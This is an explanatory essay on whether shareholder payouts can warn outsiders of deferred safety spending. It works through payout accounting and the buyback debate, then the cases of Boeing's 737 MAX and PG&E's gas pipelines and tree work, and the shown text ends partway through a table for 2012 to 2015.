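# Share buybacks and dividends as an early signal of deferred safety spending

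## What shareholder payouts are and what deferred safety spending means

A company that takes in more cash than it spends can save the surplus, use it to repay debt or expand, or pay it to shareholders. Listed companies announce these payments and report the totals in their accounts, but they publish far less about safety work. Boeing, the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the oil company BP each paid shareholders billions of dollars in years when, according to later investigations or a court, they neglected maintenance or safety. Could an outsider have treated the payments as a warning before the accidents? The same question applies to AI developers that pay no dividends, but an outsider would have to watch some other outflow of cash.

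### Payouts and free cash flow

A dividend is cash that a company pays to its shareholders in proportion to the shares they hold. In a share buyback, the company purchases its own shares, so the cash goes to the shareholders who sell. This leaves fewer shares outstanding, so profit per share can rise even if total profit does not. In *Profits Without Prosperity*, William Lazonick (2014) describes dividends as a reward for holding shares and buybacks as a reward for selling them. Shareholder payouts are the sum of dividends and buybacks.

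A hypothetical company runs an old gas pipeline. In one year its operations bring in $10 million of cash after wages, fuel, repairs and taxes, and it spends $3 million on equipment. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment, is $7 million. It pays all $7 million to shareholders, so its payout ratio (payouts divided by free cash flow in the same period) is 100%. During the year the maintenance manager asks for $1 million to inspect a stretch of pipe, and head office refuses.

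If head office had agreed, the money would have come out of cash from operations, because companies normally book inspections as a running cost. Ignoring tax, cash from operations would have been 9 and free cash flow 6, so the same payouts of 7 would have produced a ratio of 117%. The refusal therefore improved the ratio. An outsider reading the accounts would see cash from operations of 10, capital spending of 3 and payouts of 7, but would not see the request.

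In real accounts, companies choose their own definition of free cash flow. The National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) covers 205 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies. More than half of the 238 cash measures they reported made a single adjustment to cash from operations, usually for capital spending, while others adjusted for lawsuits, restructuring or acquisitions. In guidance reprinted by the accounting firm PwC, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, warn companies against presenting free cash flow as money they can spend freely, since debt repayments may still have to come out of it. Many authors avoid the problem by dividing payouts by net income, the profit left after all expenses and tax, which gives a different ratio from one based on free cash flow.

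### What a payout might reveal

At its simplest, a payout can show that money was available. The pipeline company paid out 7 and refused to spend 1 on the inspection, so it deferred the inspection by choice. An outsider can establish this from a single year's accounts if another source gives the cost of the refused work. But the availability of money is weak evidence of motive. Head office may have believed the pipe was sound, or had no crew to send. Almost any large profitable company could also have paid for almost any single repair.

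It takes several years of accounts to see what managers put first. Suppose cash from operations stays at 10 for four years while equipment spending falls from 5 to 3 and payouts rise from 5 to 7. No cash shortage forced that shift, so it reflects either a preference for payouts or something innocent, such as the end of a building programme. A public promise to pay shareholders a set share of each year's cash is also evidence of managers' priorities.

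It is a further claim that safety gets whatever is left after a promised payout. On this account managers fix the payout first and set the other budgets from the remainder. In good years nobody outside can tell, because there is enough for everything. The difference appears when cash falls, here from 10 to 8:

| $ million | Good year | Bad year, managers cut payouts | Bad year, managers cut spending |
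|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Equipment spending | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Free cash flow | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Payouts | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Payout ratio | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The payout ratio is the same in every column, so an outsider has to look at which line changed. The ratio can also mislead. A company that keeps equipment spending at 3 and payouts at 7, and borrows 2 to cover the shortfall, ends the bad year with a ratio of 140%. By that measure it looks more reckless than the company that cut its equipment budget by two thirds, though its pipes are in better shape.

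Managers seem to protect dividends more than buybacks. *Payout policy in the 21st century* (Brav, Graham and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 384 financial executives and interviews with 23 more. Among dividend payers, 94% said they try to avoid reducing the dividend per share, and 65% would raise outside money for a profitable project before cutting the dividend. Some interviewees would even give up worthwhile projects to avoid a cut. Of the companies that bought back shares, 79% decided on buybacks after settling their investment plans, and only 16% would raise outside money to protect them. If a company holds its dividend steady through a bad year, that is therefore a stronger sign than a buyback that safety gets only the money left over. These are executives' accounts of their own decisions, mostly from 2002, and the questions concerned investment projects. A maintenance budget may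 fare worse than a project with a forecast return.

### Why safety work is easy to postpone and hard to see

Deferred safety spending is spending on safety work that someone in or around the company had identified but managers then postponed, reduced or refused. The definition requires that someone had already identified the work because, after any accident, people can name precautions that nobody had thought of before. Some deferrals appear in the maintenance backlog, the record of maintenance that is due but not done, though a backlog can also grow because inspectors have started to look harder.

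Much of the work concerns process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases in industrial plants. Preventing slips, falls and other personal injuries is a separate task. These injuries are frequent enough for a company to count and compare each year, but a plant can record very few of them while a pipe corrodes.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why managers postpone this sort of work, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries that included oil and chemicals. They treat the condition of a plant as a stock that wears away unless people maintain it. A supervisor under pressure to produce more can skip a scheduled shutdown. Output rises at once and maintenance costs fall, but the equipment declines only after a delay, which they call a "grace period". When it does, output drops, the pressure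 increases, and the supervisor has even less time for maintenance.

Their subject was productivity, where the decline eventually shows up in the figures. Accidents also depend on chance. If the uninspected pipe has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the executive who refused the inspection will look right in 99 years out of 100, but the chance of a failure within ten years is still about 10%. An executive who approves the inspection has no visible result to point to, whether or not the pipe would have failed. A dividend cut, by contrast, gets an immediate reaction. In the survey by Brav and colleagues, 88% of the dividend payers agreed that reducing the dividend has negative consequences.

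Outsiders cannot easily track safety spending because companies do not report it separately. Repairs are counted under operating costs, training and staffing under wages, and safer design under the development budget. US companies had to publish a schedule of repair and maintenance expenses until the SEC abolished it, along with other schedules, in December 1994. Companies and accounting firms had called the schedules redundant, while financial analysts objected to dropping them. Few companies kept publishing the figure voluntarily. In a 2000 rule proposal, the SEC mentioned delaying maintenance as a way managers may properly defer an expense.

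Unlike companies, US federal agencies have to report deferred maintenance and repairs, as the National Academies describe. FASAB's *SFFAS 42*, an accounting standard for the federal government, defines these as work not done when it should have been or when it was scheduled. The gap in company accounts therefore depends on what regulators require.

### The dispute over buybacks

The argument about payouts is older and broader than the question of safety. Lazonick, a critic, calculates that 449 companies in the S&P 500 spent 54% of their earnings on buybacks and another 37% on dividends from 2003 to 2012, which left little for investment or higher pay. He contrasts the decades after the Second World War, when large companies kept and reinvested their profits, with a later practice he calls "downsize-and-distribute". He puts much of the blame on executive pay. The 500 best-paid US executives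 in 2012 received 78% of their pay in stock options and stock awards, so the people who decide on a buyback gain when it lifts the share price. Palladino and Lazonick (2022), in *Regulating Stock Buybacks*, add that buybacks paid for with heavy borrowing leave companies financially fragile. The critics have had some political success, with a 2022 US law that put a 1% tax on buybacks.

Fried and Wang (2018) reply in *Are Buybacks Really Shortchanging Investment?* that such figures leave out the money companies raise from shareholders. S&P 500 companies paid out 96% of their net income from 2007 to 2016, but they also issued $3.3 trillion of new shares, which reduces the net figure to 50%. Over the same period, their spending on research and equipment rose, and their cash holdings grew from $2.8 trillion to $4.3 trillion. Investors can also put the money they receive into younger companies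 that need it. Subtracting new shares is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't change the figure for a company that issues none, like the pipeline operator, where all 7 million has left the company.

Alex Edmans, professor of finance at London Business School, argues in *Do Share Buybacks Really Destroy Long-Term Value?* (2020) that companies choose their investments first and buy back shares with cash that has no better use. This agrees with what the executives told Brav and colleagues about buybacks, but not with what they said about dividends. Edmans acknowledges an exception, citing a study in which companies that bought back shares to meet analysts' earnings forecasts went on to cut jobs and investment. He blames the fixation on quarterly earnings. If the same pressure leads managers to buy back shares and to cut maintenance, the buyback is still a warning sign, whether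 or not it causes the cuts.

Average effects can hide spending cuts at the companies most relevant to deferred safety work. In *The Investment Effects of Legalizing Share Buybacks*, Wang reports from research across many countries that total investment rose after governments legalized buybacks, although some mature companies cut their capital spending. He suggests that a ban might prop up such spending at roughly 7% of firms while hurting the other 93%, which is a strong argument against a ban. But a mature company with plenty of cash and old equipment is also where one would look for deferred safety work. Jonathan Ford (2019), a *Financial Times* columnist, pointed out that companies with large investment needs, such as Boeing, also buy back shares.

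For any one company, the two sides disagree about whether the cash was surplus. *Politics and Regulation of Share Repurchases* (Iyer, Rao and Xu, 2022) uses the economists' definition of free cash flow, which is what remains after debt payments and the best level of investment. If the pipe inspection was worth doing, the invented company had 6 million to give away, and its payout of 7 million included a million that was not surplus. The paper treats safety spending above the legal minimum as a form of overinvestment that limits on buybacks could produce, but such spending is overinvestment only if regulators have set the minimum high enough. Where some of the harm from an accident would fall on passengers or neighbours, a repair can be a poor use of shareholders' money and still be well worth doing. The paper also tests whether buybacks harm companies' cash reserves, hiring, pay and pensions,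 among other things, and finds no damage, but its predictions do not cover accidents or maintenance budgets.

### Four questions for each case

General evidence of this kind cannot settle whether payouts warned of a particular disaster. For that, each case has to answer the same questions.

- Were the payouts public before the accident? A figure that came out in a later lawsuit could not have warned anyone.
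- Did the company defer specific safety work? A general impression of stinginess is not enough. There has to be an inspection, a repair, a post or a design change that somebody asked for and did not get.
- Did an investigation link the two? Investigators or a court may have found only that payouts and neglect fell in the same years. It is much stronger evidence if internal documents show managers cutting the work in order to protect the payout.
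- Did comparable companies pay out as much without an accident?

An early signal is a fact outsiders could observe before an accident that makes the accident more likely than at comparable companies. Whether payouts qualify depends on the base rate, which is how common large payouts are among all such companies. A company that shows the signal and has no accident is a false positive. Fried and Wang found that S&P 500 payouts were 96% of net income over a decade, so an outsider who flagged every company with payouts near that level would have had a very long list, and most of the companies on it had no disaster.

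## Boeing: buybacks before the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing would have been high on that list. From the start of 2013 to March 2019 it paid its shareholders 146% of its profits, according to figures that Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç published in the US magazine The American Prospect in May 2019. By then two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners had crashed. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

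The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger, more fuel-efficient engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this could tip the nose up too far. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both crashed flights, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

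Much of the public evidence about Boeing's decisions comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff investigated for 18 months, using internal Boeing emails and interviews with the programme's managers.

### The payouts and the dates

Boeing stopped buying back shares in 2009 and started again in 2013. The table sets its buybacks beside the main decisions on the MAX.

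| Year | Buybacks ($ billion) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | None | August: Boeing announces that it will put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft |
| 2012 | None | Boeing cuts test hours on the MAX to save money |
| 2013 | 2.8 | Managers refuse an extra airspeed safeguard |
| 2014 | 6.0 | Boeing ties part of its executives' long-term pay to shareholder returns |
| 2015 | 6.8 | December: a Boeing employee asks whether one failed sensor could mislead MCAS |
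| 2016 | 7.0 | Boeing's leaders commit to returning all free cash flow to shareholders |
| 2017 | 9.2 | March: the US aviation regulator certifies the MAX. August: Boeing finds a dead warning alert and puts off the repair |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 29 October: Lion Air crash. 17 December: the board raises the dividend and the buyback limit |
| 2019 | 2.7 | 10 March: Ethiopian Airlines crash. 24 April: Boeing announces that it has suspended buybacks |

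Boeing spent roughly $43.4 billion on buybacks from 2013 to 2019. The House committee gives $43.1 billion of buybacks and $17.4 billion of dividends "between 2013 and 2019", but it took both totals from Lazonick and Sakinç, who stopped counting at the end of March 2019. The committee's buyback total is the $40.8 billion spent from 2013 to 2018 plus the $2.3 billion that Boeing (2019) reported for the first quarter of 2019. Boeing (2020) reported $2.65 billion for all of 2019, so the early cut-off makes little difference to buybacks. It matters more for dividends, because Boeing paid another $3.5 billion between April and December 2019. That brings the seven-year dividend total to about $20.9 billion and total payouts to about $64 billion.

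By subtraction, dividends from 2013 to 2017 came to about $12.3 billion, well under half of the $31.8 billion spent on buybacks over the same period. Boeing's results allow a fuller comparison for 2018 and 2019.

| $ billion | 2018 | 2019 | January to March 2019 | April to December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 15.3 | −2.4 | 2.8 | −5.2 |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
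| Free cash flow | 13.6 | −4.3 | 2.3 | −6.6 |
| Buybacks | 9.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Dividends | 3.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Payout ratio | 95% | Not meaningful | 153% | Not meaningful |
| Research and development | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

In 2018, Boeing nearly kept its promise to pay out all its free cash flow. The same payouts were 124% of its net income. Airlines pay for aircraft in instalments before delivery, so in a year of strong orders Boeing takes in more cash than it books as profit. That explains some of the 146% in Lazonick and Sakinç's figures, though they think Boeing should have kept the deposits.

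Boeing's payout of 153% of free cash flow in early 2019 is also weak evidence that it was draining its cash between the two crashes. It had paid out 146% in the first quarter of 2018, before either crash, and its cash tends to arrive later in the year.

After the second crash, Boeing's managers stopped the buybacks and kept the dividend, much as the executives surveyed by Brav and colleagues said they would. Over the last nine months of 2019, Boeing spent $6.6 billion more on operations and equipment than it took in, but it still paid $3.5 billion in dividends, and its debt rose from $14.7 billion to $27.3 billion. Research spending on commercial aircraft fell from $2.2 billion in 2018 to just under $2 billion, though the drop may have had ordinary causes, such as development work coming to an end. The accidents had already happened, so these dividends could not have been an early signal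 of them.

Critics most often cite the board's decision of 17 December 2018. Seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing (2018) announced a 20% rise in the quarterly dividend, to $2.055 a share, and a new limit of $20 billion on buybacks. In the *Fortune* article *The forces behind Boeing's long descent*, Catchpole (2020) calls this an "additional $20 billion buyback", which overstates the increase. The new limit replaced one of $18 billion from the previous December, of which Boeing had used half, so managers were allowed, but not required, to buy about $11 billion more.

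Boeing already knew of problems with MCAS when its board made its usual yearly announcement on 17 December 2018. In early November, the company had sent airlines a bulletin on false sensor readings that pushed the nose down. Pilots' unions had then learned of MCAS and complained that nobody had told them about it. Boeing's engineers were working on a correction with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and a Boeing presentation to the FAA on how it had developed and certified MCAS carries the same date as the board's announcement.

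Investors do not seem to have taken the payouts as a warning. The share price fell from $369.44 on 5 November to $304.55 on the day of the announcement, then rose to a record close of $440.62 on 1 March 2019 (Fortune, 2019), the day the larger dividend was due. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came nine days later.

### What Boeing refused, postponed or avoided

The committee's findings include several pieces of safety work that meet or nearly meet the definition of deferred safety spending. In most cases, a manager gave a reason or a Boeing document recorded one.

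| Item | What Boeing did | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat testing of the electronics (2012) | Cut it by 2,000 hours | Cost |
| Synthetic airspeed (2013) | Refused an engineer's request | Cost, and the aim of avoiding simulator training |
| Modern crew-alerting system (2013) | Asked the FAA for an exception and got it | Expense and impracticality |
| Simulator training for pilots (from 2011) | Made avoiding it a design objective | Training rules, with a financial penalty attached |
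| Repair of the "disagree" alert (2017) | Put it off until 2020 | Schedule: to coincide with a later model |

Synthetic airspeed is a speed that a computer estimates from other measurements, which crews can check against the ordinary airspeed readings. Boeing's 787 Dreamliner already had it. When an engineer proposed it for the MAX in February 2013, managers objected to the cost. They also feared that a new feature would require pilots moving from the older 737 to train in a simulator, which the programme had a directive to prevent.

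In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, promising a discount of at least $1 million on every aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have reached almost $400 million. In 2018 Boeing spent that much on buybacks every two or three weeks. The clause was probably the smaller part of Boeing's incentive to avoid simulator training. Airlines wanted a MAX that their existing pilots could fly after a short course, and this was one of Boeing's main selling points against Airbus. Boeing would have had the same reason to avoid the training even if it had paid no dividends.

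Boeing had evidence that pilots needed the training. In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing's engineers copied the result into at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA or airlines.

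The sensor alert is the clearest case of Boeing postponing a safety repair. It was standard equipment on every MAX and should have warned the crew whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error had tied it to an optional display, which left it inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing missed the error when it tested the software in July 2015 and found it in August 2017. A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA then agreed to leave the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce the larger MAX-10. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert didn't work, and the manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

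Managers seem to have delayed the software update because it was convenient to combine two jobs, and no one recorded cost as the reason. Boeing spent $9.2 billion on buybacks that year. The FAA did not class the alert as necessary for safety, although its acting head later said that Boeing had to deliver aircraft with a working one because it was part of the approved design.

Cost was a factor in decisions about test hours and the crew-alerting system, which displays faults in order of importance and has been common on newly designed airliners since 1982. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without one. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument about expense, so it shared in the decision to leave the system out.

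In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality. Pierson testified that when they met in July, he said the military would halt production over problems like these, and the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." His testimony is the only source for that reply. Boeing kept increasing output and brought back retired employees to keep the lines moving.

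The list weakens a simple story in which payouts crowded out safety. The recorded reasons don't mention dividends or buybacks, only the budget and schedule of the MAX programme, which the committee attributes to the race against Airbus. Much of the damage also came early. The Southwest contract dates from 2011 and the test cuts from 2012. Boeing bought back no shares in 2012, so buybacks would have given outsiders no warning that year. Managers refused synthetic airspeed in February of the year buybacks resumed.

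The committee discusses payouts only briefly. In a chapter on Boeing's history, it repeats the totals and reports Lazonick's view that the payouts "may have played key roles" in underspending on testing and safety analysis. It presents this link as an argument by Lazonick and other critics. The five themes it draws from its own evidence are production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who act for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the regulator.

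### What outsiders could read beforehand

Boeing's buybacks, dividends, executive pay and promise to return all free cash flow were all public within months. In May 2016, more than two years before the first crash, Ostrower (2016) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Boeing's Buyback Spending Makes Some Analysts Jittery* that Boeing had spent $19 billion on its own shares in three years, including a record $3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2016.

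The analysts feared that the cash would run out. They thought Boeing was near the peak of its sales cycle and would soon cut output of its profitable 777. Customers were also paying early. United Airlines had brought forward about $330 million of payments in the last quarter of 2015 and Alaska Airlines another $72 million, and an executive at one leasing company said that Boeing gave better prices in return for such payments. Boeing still had to recover nearly $29 billion of deferred costs on the 787, and it might soon need money for a new jet. Robert Stallard of RBC Capital Markets warned that "the upward trajectory on cash runs out next year". Other analysts and investors defended the buybacks on the usual ground that Boeing had no better use for the money, and Boeing replied that its research and capital spending were both rising.

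Ostrower's article doesn't discuss the safety of the aircraft. The analysts' financial warning also proved wrong, at least at first. Boeing expected about $10 billion of cash from operations in 2016, and by 2018 it was making $15.3 billion. An investor who sold in May 2016 because of the analysts' doubts would have missed a large rise in the share price. Operating cash flow collapsed in 2019, but only because regulators had grounded the MAX. The analysts had seen that Boeing was paying out nearly everything it earned, but they used this to make a prediction about its finances rather than its safety.

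The article also reported that Boeing was planning to cut staff while it raised output, which might have meant more to a safety specialist than the $19 billion. One analyst counted this as a benefit to cash flow. Two years later, Pierson was complaining about schedule pressure in Renton. But many manufacturers raise output with fewer workers and have no accident, and an outsider could not have known what was happening on the factory floor.

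Outsiders could not see the specific deferrals at the time. Boeing did not acknowledge that the alert was not working until after the Lion Air crash. The emails on synthetic airspeed and the clause in the Southwest contract came out only after both crashes, through whistleblowers, reporters and the committee's demands for records. By mid-November 2018, however, outsiders knew that Boeing had installed a system able to push the nose down and had not told pilots about it. This was a far better reason for alarm than the dividend the board announced a month later.

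### Would the money have made a difference?

Lazonick and Sakinç make the fullest argument linking Boeing's buybacks to the MAX's design. By the end of 2012, they point out, Boeing had more than 2,500 orders for the MAX, worth an estimated $140 billion. With years of income apparently secure, it began paying out far more than its profits. Executives gained from this, including Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, who received $95.9 million from 2015 to 2018, 51% of it from stock options and stock awards. Lazonick and Sakinç estimate that an entirely new aircraft would have cost about $7 billion more than putting new engines on the old one, or roughly a year's buybacks. A new aircraft would not have had the design problem that led to MCAS.

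They do not claim that Boeing gave up the new aircraft to pay for buybacks, and say the reason needs further investigation. Boeing bought back no shares in 2011, when it made that decision, so the payouts in the table cannot have used the money for the aircraft. Their better evidence is from 2004 to 2008, when Boeing spent $11.0 billion on buybacks and $4.8 billion on dividends although, in their view, the need for a new mid-sized airliner was already clear.

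Boeing also had reasons besides money not to design a new aircraft in 2011. Airbus had launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency from its engines. The following month the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a new small aircraft might appear towards the end of the decade. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, until then an exclusive Boeing customer, reportedly told Boeing that he was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced the re-engined 737 and had commitments for 496 of them. A new design would have come years too late for American. The 787 had also just run three years late and $25 billion over budget. Scott Hamilton, an aviation consultant whom Catchpole interviewed, says of the managers who chose the MAX that "their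 hand was forced".

Hamilton also argues that if Boeing had returned only half of its free cash flow after 2016, it "could have funded an entire airplane program". Half of the buybacks from 2016 to 2018 comes to $12.6 billion, and an industry analyst put the cost of developing a new aircraft in 2011 at around $10 billion. Even if costs had overrun as badly as on the 787, half of all payouts from 2013 to 2019, about $32 billion, would have come close to covering them. But the aircraft that Boeing kept postponing after 2016 was a larger one, for about 250 passengers, intended to fill a gap between the 737 and the 787. The MAX made its first flight in 2016, and airlines would have kept flying it even if Boeing had built the larger aircraft.

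A new aircraft would not necessarily have been safer. The 787 was new when regulators grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fires. US accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA, much as the House committee later did with the MAX.

MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor is the hardest part of the design to explain by a shortage of money. Every MAX already carried two of these sensors, so comparing them would have taken extra software and testing but no extra sensor. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. When someone asked in June 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly, a colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety matter. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a more powerful version of MCAS in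 March 2016 and told the committee that he had not known it relied on a single sensor. These look like errors of judgment and communication. Boeing later corrected the design by connecting MCAS to both sensors.

Cost may also have affected the sensor design indirectly. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean higher costs and "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical. Doing so would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. The desire to save on certification and training may therefore have removed checks that would have caught the reliance on a single sensor. Pressure for shareholder returns plausibly contributed to that desire, but it is just as plausible that competition with Airbus was enough to explain it.

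Boeing refused some items on grounds of cost, including 2,000 hours of testing and synthetic airspeed. Its payouts show only that it could easily have paid for them, even in 2013, when it spent $2.8 billion on buybacks. The managers of the MAX programme were working to a budget that depended little on the company's total cash. In 2016 Muilenburg promised to double profit margins to the mid-teens, which must have tightened budgets further, although Boeing had settled most of the MAX's design by then. Boeing also rewarded Teal for keeping to the schedule, giving him restricted stock options after the first flight.

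The case also bears on Iyer and colleagues' idea that safety spending beyond the legal minimum is overinvestment. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had followed the rules. An internal FAA review in early 2019, which the agency never finished, found no breach in the handling of MCAS. If that is right, the legal minimum allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could bring down an airliner. Shareholders also lost money. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, about two years of buybacks at the 2018 rate.

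### The door plug of January 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of another MAX during Alaska Airlines flight 1282, though everyone on board survived. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. All four bolts that should have held it were missing, according to Dollars & Sense's *As Boeing Cracks, Is It Capitalism or Kafka?* (2024).

When a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, Boeing had not bought back shares or paid a dividend for years, so anyone using payouts to gauge neglect would have expected the risk to have fallen. The failure was more like the factory problems Pierson complained about in 2018 than the result of a budget decision by the board. Bolts were missing, which is an assembly fault, and fitting them costs almost nothing.

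Lazonick still held this view in 2024, when he told *Business Insider* that the aim of maximizing shareholder value was "built into the structure of these companies" and that new chief executives or more engineers would not fix it. INET, the institute that funded his research, posted the comments on its website. If he is right, that aim can persist for years after the payouts stop, so an outsider cannot take the end of buybacks as a sign that a company has become safer. His account is also hard to test, because it fits Boeing whether the company pays out everything or nothing.

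The earlier payouts could also have done harm by leaving Boeing with little in reserve. At the end of 2018, after six years of buybacks, its $117 billion in assets exceeded its liabilities by only $410 million. A year later, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $8.3 billion. A company in that position has less to spend on experienced staff and slower production, and this may have affected work in the factory, but the evidence on the door plug does not establish that it did.

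## Pacific Gas and Electric: dividends, gas pipelines and power lines

PG&E serves about 16 million people in northern and central California. Unlike Boeing, which negotiated its prices and chose its own budgets, PG&E needs approval for both from a state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Its profits, and so its dividends, depend partly on how its spending compares with what the CPUC allowed.

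### How a regulated utility earns money

Every three years PG&E files a forecast of its costs, and the CPUC decides how much the company may collect from customers. Running costs, which include repairs, inspections and tree trimming, are passed on to customers with no profit added. The company earns its profit on the rate base, the money it has invested in pipes, towers and other equipment and has not yet written off. One version of the calculation in a CPUC rate-case table applies an allowed return of 8.06% to a rate base of $20.5 billion, which gives about $1.65 billion a year. Customers pay this on top of $5.6 billion of operating expenses, including taxes and depreciation. The 8.06% covers interest to lenders as well as profit, and the part of the rate base financed by shareholders earns 10.40%.

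Suppose the CPUC allows $100 million for maintenance and the company spends $90 million. Customers still pay $100 million, so the remaining $10 million becomes profit before tax, unless the CPUC has ordered the company to return unspent money. If the company spends $110 million, shareholders bear the extra until the next rate case. Shareholders can, however, earn a return on new equipment. If the company spends $100 million on new towers, and half of that is shareholders' money, they can earn about $5.2 million on their half in the first year. A manager who cared only about profit would therefore spend as little on maintenance as the regulator tolerated and build as much new equipment as it approved.

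This picture is simplified, because the CPUC can let a utility record unforeseen costs and ask customers to pay them later, as it did for the extra tree inspections PG&E began during the 2014 drought. But the incentive still links neglected maintenance to profit in a way that is absent from Boeing's accounts.

### Why the dividend means something different here

In 2018 Boeing paid shareholders out of the $13.6 billion left after it had covered its operations and equipment. PG&E told a court in its *Response to Second Order to Show Cause* (2019) that it consistently spends more cash than its operations generate and relies on lenders and new shareholders for the difference. Its free cash flow is negative, so the payout ratio has no meaning.

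The company therefore raised money from shareholders while it was paying them. According to PG&E's annual report, the parent company, PG&E Corporation, issued $842 million of new shares in 2016 and passed $835 million on to the utility. It paid $921 million in dividends the same year. The dividends exceeded the money from new shares by $79 million, so together the two transactions took a little cash out of the business. This weakens the company's argument that dividends bring in money for the grid.

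The CPUC requires PG&E to keep a balance between debt and equity (shareholders' money), so it cannot borrow everything it needs. PG&E argued that investors buy utility shares largely for a stable dividend and that some institutions will not hold shares that pay none, so without a dividend it would raise less equity and build less. But retained profit also counts as equity, so PG&E could have kept its profits and sold fewer shares. Its case depends on how badly investors would have reacted to losing the dividend. The executives surveyed by Brav and colleagues feared that reaction too, and utility shareholders are probably less forgiving than most.

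The CPUC seems to have agreed with PG&E about dividends. In 2015, it set the company's penalty for a fatal gas explosion at an amount that would let PG&E keep paying them, as the company's lawyers pointed out to the court.

They also wrote that utilities regularly pay dividends except in financial distress. If so, an outsider cannot use a steady dividend to tell a dangerous utility from a safe one. PG&E's payouts were also not high for a large company, so an outsider screening for unusually high payouts would have missed it. Its net income from 2013 to 2017, as listed in its *Computation of Ratios of Earnings to Fixed Charges*, totaled $6.2 billion, and it paid out roughly 70% of that. S&P 500 companies paid out 96% over the decade Fried and Wang studied.

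### San Bruno and the gas audit

In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. Eight people died, 58 were injured and more than 100 homes burned. In August 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of five counts of knowingly and wilfully violating pipeline safety standards and one of obstructing the investigation. PG&E had kept pipeline records that it knew were inaccurate. The judge imposed the maximum fine and the maximum probation of five years, with an independent monitor.

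After the explosion, the CPUC commissioned Overland Consulting to compare what PG&E had collected for its gas transmission system with what it had spent. The audit, which the CPUC published in January 2012, covered roughly the 15 years before the explosion. Overland found that PG&E had spent about $39 million less on operations and maintenance than its rates allowed for, and about $93 million less on capital projects. From 1999 to 2010, the gas transmission and storage business took in about $430 million more than its authorized revenue.

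The missing $10 million in the example is about 1% of the $921 million that PG&E Corporation paid in dividends in 2016, so an outsider would learn almost nothing about it from the dividend. Comparing allowed and actual spending can reveal the gap, but the CPUC made that comparison only after the explosion.

### Dividends and trees, 2012 to 2017

PG&E's electricity business had a different problem. Its low-voltage distribution lines run on wooden poles about 40 feet high, within reach of falling trees. When a branch pushes two bare wires together, sparks and molten metal can drop onto dry grass. California law requires utilities to keep branches clear of the wires and to remove trees that might fall on them.

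In July 2019 PG&E told a court that it had paid $5.1 billion in dividends from 2012 to 2017, according to Courthouse News. It paid $921 million of that in 2016 and about $1 billion in 2017, so it paid an average of about $800 million a year from 2012 to 2015. The table lists the dividends alongside measures of tree work and fires. Most of these measures come from *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Response to Request for Information* (2019), which the company filed in answer to lawyers for fire victims.

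| Year | Dividends ($ billion) | Hazard trees PG&E worked on | Fires linked to its equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.8 (average) | 30,000 to 39,000 | No reports required |
| 2013 | 0.8 (average) | 30,000 to 39,000 | No reports required |
| 2014 | 0.8 (average) | About 57,000 | 254 |
| 2015 | 0.8 (average) | More than 100,000 | 435 |
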